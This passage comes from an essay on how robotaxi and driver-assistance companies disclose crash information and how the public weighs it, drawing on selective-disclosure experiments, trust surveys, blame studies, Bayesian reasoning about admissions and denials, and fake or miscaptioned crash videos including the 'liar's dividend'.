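The result about feedback is also relevant to crashes, because the public seldom learns what a company left out, and may learn it only years later, as in the Key Largo case. People therefore have few chances to learn how suspicious to be.

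A company can also mislead by disclosing only some of the facts, such as the car's speed but not when it braked. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment that compared senders who could reveal one attribute with senders who could reveal two. Senders with two attributes disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious, so the senders had disclosed more than they needed to. A company that understood the receivers better could have exploited them.

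These experiments used simple games in which nobody was hurt. A bereaved family or a reporter may be much more suspicious of a company than a laboratory player is of a stranger. Still, the games show that people can miss what silence implies even when the rules are clear and they have no loyalty to the other side.

### The best clip out of millions of miles

A company can also mislead people by choosing which true evidence to show. In May 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, posted a video of one of its cars steering around a vehicle that had crashed into a freeway wall in Los Angeles and stopped in the car's path, as 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026) reports. The video is good evidence that the software handled that emergency well, but Waymo could choose it from recordings of an enormous number of miles, so it is weak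 evidence of how the software usually handles emergencies.

In one version of this problem in Milgrom's paper, the buyer has time to consider only a few pieces of data, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this version with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, the computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A, the best evidence that the urn was red, was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, then could show the receiver at most one or at most three of them, depending on the version of the game. Receivers earned more for accurately estimating the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that estimate was higher,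 whatever the urn's colour.

Bayes' rule shows how much selection should matter. If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the receiver should be 82% sure that the urn is red, because 45/(45 + 10) = 0.82. If the sender could choose from ten balls, an A is weaker evidence, since about 65% of senders with a yellow urn would have one to show, and the receiver should be only 60% sure. With 50 balls to choose from, nearly every sender has an A, so seeing one should leave the receiver at 50%, as if the sender had shown nothing.

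The senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts. When they had only one ball, they showed it 66% of the time, somewhat less than predicted. When they could choose one from 10 or 50, they almost always showed a ball, and usually a good one. With an A scored as 4 and a D or no ball scored as 1, the average score rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with 10.

Receivers became more sceptical as the sender had more to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their errors were about as large when the sender selected evidence as when the sender concealed it. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. These results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, after receivers had repeatedly seen the urn's true colour and every ball the sender could have shown, so feedback may reduce this kind of trust without eliminating it.

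Farina and colleagues found that a minority of senders were "deception averse" and didn't exploit the receivers. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but consistently avoided doing so when it was yellow. Some companies may behave like this, but an outsider who sees one flattering clip can't tell whether it came from one of them.

In the experiment, forcing senders to show a fixed number of balls would have achieved little when they had many to choose from, because they already showed that many. A law that only required robotaxi companies to publish "safety videos" would have the same weakness. NHTSA's crash reporting order is better in this respect because it specifies which crashes a company must report, but the company can still choose which facts to include in the narrative, as Cruise did.

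### What the surveys measure

In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% said companies should have to tell regulators about any collision or other dangerous incident involving one of their self-driving vehicles. The current federal order requires less, because it leaves out near misses. This result doesn't show how many of these people would believe the reports, and support might have been lower if the question had mentioned any drawbacks.

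Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports that 71% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

Few adults have ridden in a self-driving car so far. Pew found that 5% had, and Batur and Pendyala report about 7% from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. The difference could come from how the questions were worded or how people were recruited.

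It isn't clear whether attitudes are improving. In *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, Puma reports that AAA, the American motoring association, found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, while six in ten were still afraid to. Over a longer period, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with robotaxis had declined, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways had increased. The drivers' most common concern was that the system would malfunction. The small rise AAA found is compatible with this decline because it covers only one year.

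People's answers also depend on the situation they are asked to imagine. JD Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners in April. Of the seven uses of self-driving vehicles in the survey, owners were most comfortable with trucks that carry goods. Yet only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with a fully automated semi-truck, perhaps because they pictured it driving next to them.

### Comfort, use and belief

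In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The ride may have made them more comfortable, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to book a ride, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride, and ideally offer free rides to a random half of them.

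Pew's figures also show that attitudes and use are only loosely connected. Most of the riders, 60%, did not describe themselves as extremely or very comfortable, and most of the people who are that comfortable have never taken a ride. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 50 have taken a ride, and 20 of them are that comfortable. About 930 have not, and 5% of them, or roughly 46, are that comfortable too. Many of those 46 may live somewhere without robotaxis.

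A growing number of passengers doesn't prove that the public believes a company. Someone may take a robotaxi because it's cheap or because the fleet's injury rate is low, and still doubt what the company says about a particular crash. People who refuse to ride may still accept a company's account because a federal investigator has confirmed it.

### Whom do people blame?

People's existing ideas about blame may also affect how receptive they are to a company's account of a crash. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared how people blame automated vehicles and human drivers for mistakes. In two studies, how much people blamed either one depended on how difficult the situation was. But they blamed the automated vehicles more than the human drivers, even though some situations could be harder for a machine and others for a person.

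When a company says a human would have done no better, its audience will probably consider how difficult the situation was, but may still hold the software to a higher standard, which would weaken the company's argument. The higher standard may be rational, because a software fault could be present in every car in the fleet, while other drivers don't necessarily share the failing that led one driver to make a mistake.

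The pattern is different when a person and the software share the driving. In the study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants mainly blamed the driver. They recognised that the driver was less aware of the situation and less able to intervene, but this didn't make them hold the driver less responsible, as the researchers had expected it would. This was true even when the driver's mind had wandered unintentionally.

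People's judgements of blame seem to depend a great deal on whether someone in the car could have taken over. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which the car had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding the software, and people shifted the blame towards the vehicle or its manufacturer. A company that sells a Level 2 system may therefore find it easy to persuade the public that the driver was responsible, even if the system's design encouraged the driver to stop paying attention. A robotaxi company cannot make that argument when the driver's seat is empty.

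*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, even though they had no direct control. One reason was that people expected the occupants to foresee that the car might cause harm. In another study it reviews, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash if the car had been driving itself than if a person had been driving. An analysis of social media comments found that some people blamed the publicity around the vehicles, which is relevant to products with names like "Full Self-Driving".

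Blame and belief are different, however, and someone could accept Tesla's evidence about the pedal in Katy but still blame Tesla.

### Explanations, apologies and denials

People in the blame experiments judged a crash, not a company's response to it. Bayes' rule at least gives a way to predict how much different responses should change a reasonable listener's mind about what happened.

A bare denial should change a listener's belief about the cause least, because a company at fault has as much reason to issue one as a company that isn't. An admission should change it much more. Suppose a company would always say "our software caused this" when it was true, and would say it in only 1% of cases when it was false. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the software was the cause should then be 99% sure after hearing the admission. An apology that admits nothing specific may comfort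 the victim, but it gives the listener almost no information about the cause.

An explanation should be more convincing than a denial if it includes details that other people can check, such as the event at the golf course. An independent investigation should be the most convincing, provided the investigators don't rely entirely on the company's data. In the Katy case, people therefore had better reason to be persuaded by the NTSB's preliminary findings than by the Tesla executives' posts, although both supported the same claim about the pedal.

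A false statement also makes a company's later true statements less believable. Someone who learned that Cruise had kept telling reporters about a "complete stop" might have raised their estimate of f from 10% to 50%. The next time Cruise truthfully said that a person had been driving, that listener would be 67% sure of it instead of 91%. One incident may not justify such a large change, but any increase in f would lower the listener's confidence in a true statement.

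Real listeners may not behave as predicted. In the disclosure experiments, people drew the wrong conclusions from silence and selected evidence, so they may well misjudge apologies and denials too.

### Fake crashes and false captions

Video from outside the company has been one of the best checks on company accounts, including in Echo Park and Katy. Its value depends on viewers trusting that it is real, and AI has made convincing fake video easy to produce.

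In June 2025, an eight-second clip appeared to show a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole behind a television reporter in Mexico City. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) found that some viewers mistook it for real news. The clip carried the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, and an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools. In August 2026, a post on X shared a clip of a McLaren driver climbing onto the roof of his moving car before it crashed into a truck. Malashenko (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced the clip to an account that publishes AI-generated content.

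Neither clip involved a self-driving car, but a harmless fake from April 2026 showed a squirrel spinning on top of a Waymo. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, identified it as fake from a faint watermark, background glitches and the result of an AI detection tool. But anyone who can make that clip could presumably make one of a Waymo hitting a cyclist and crop out a visible watermark.

Real footage with the wrong caption can mislead people as badly as fake footage. In July 2025, two Waymos collided at Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport with no passengers in either car. People then shared video of the crash as evidence that two Tesla robotaxis had hit each other in Austin, according to LatestLY. A tool that detects AI-generated images would not have helped, because the video was real. Waymo helped by confirming that the crash was its own. Its statement was easy to believe, since a company has little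 reason to claim someone else's collision.

The golf course video was also real, and the dispute was over who was driving. So a viewer has to ask whether a clip is genuine, where and when it was filmed, and what happened before it starts. A second video from another angle or damage at the scene can help answer all of these questions.

### Calling real footage fake

As fake videos become more common, genuine ones become less persuasive. Suppose a witness posts a genuine phone video of a robotaxi running a red light, and viewers had previously thought there was a 50% chance that it did. If someone would produce a convincing fake in only 1% of the cases where the car had not run the light, the video should make viewers 99% sure that it had. If that figure were 20%, they should be only 83% sure.

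A company can take advantage of doubt about recordings without faking any. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 to describe how dishonest people benefit when the public learns how easy it is to fake a recording, because more people will believe them when they dismiss real evidence against them (Michigan Public, 2023).

In a California lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla had crashed, his family's case drew on Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot, including a 2016 conference interview in which he said that a Model S or Model X could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Attorneys Claim Deepfake Defense in Tesla Autopilot Case* reports that Tesla's lawyers wrote that they could not "admit or deny the authenticity" of the recordings, and suggested that they might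 be deepfakes, meaning AI-made imitations of a real person.

Tesla therefore stopped short of claiming that the recordings were fake. But it was unusually well placed to find out whether they were, because they featured its own chief executive. He had also given the interview at a conference, so other people there could have confirmed what he said.

Nayak and O'Kane (2023) report in *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety* that Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling". She objected that Tesla's reasoning would make Musk's public statements "immune" because he is famous, and ordered him to testify under oath about whether he had made them.

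A judge can settle whether a recording is genuine by ordering the person in it to answer questions. A resident whose doorbell camera filmed a crash cannot do that if a company hints that the clip is fake, but can keep the original file, which is easier to examine than a copy from social media, and look for a neighbour whose camera filmed the same crash. The company can answer doubts about its own video more easily by releasing the car's logs with it, though a sceptic could doubt the logs too.
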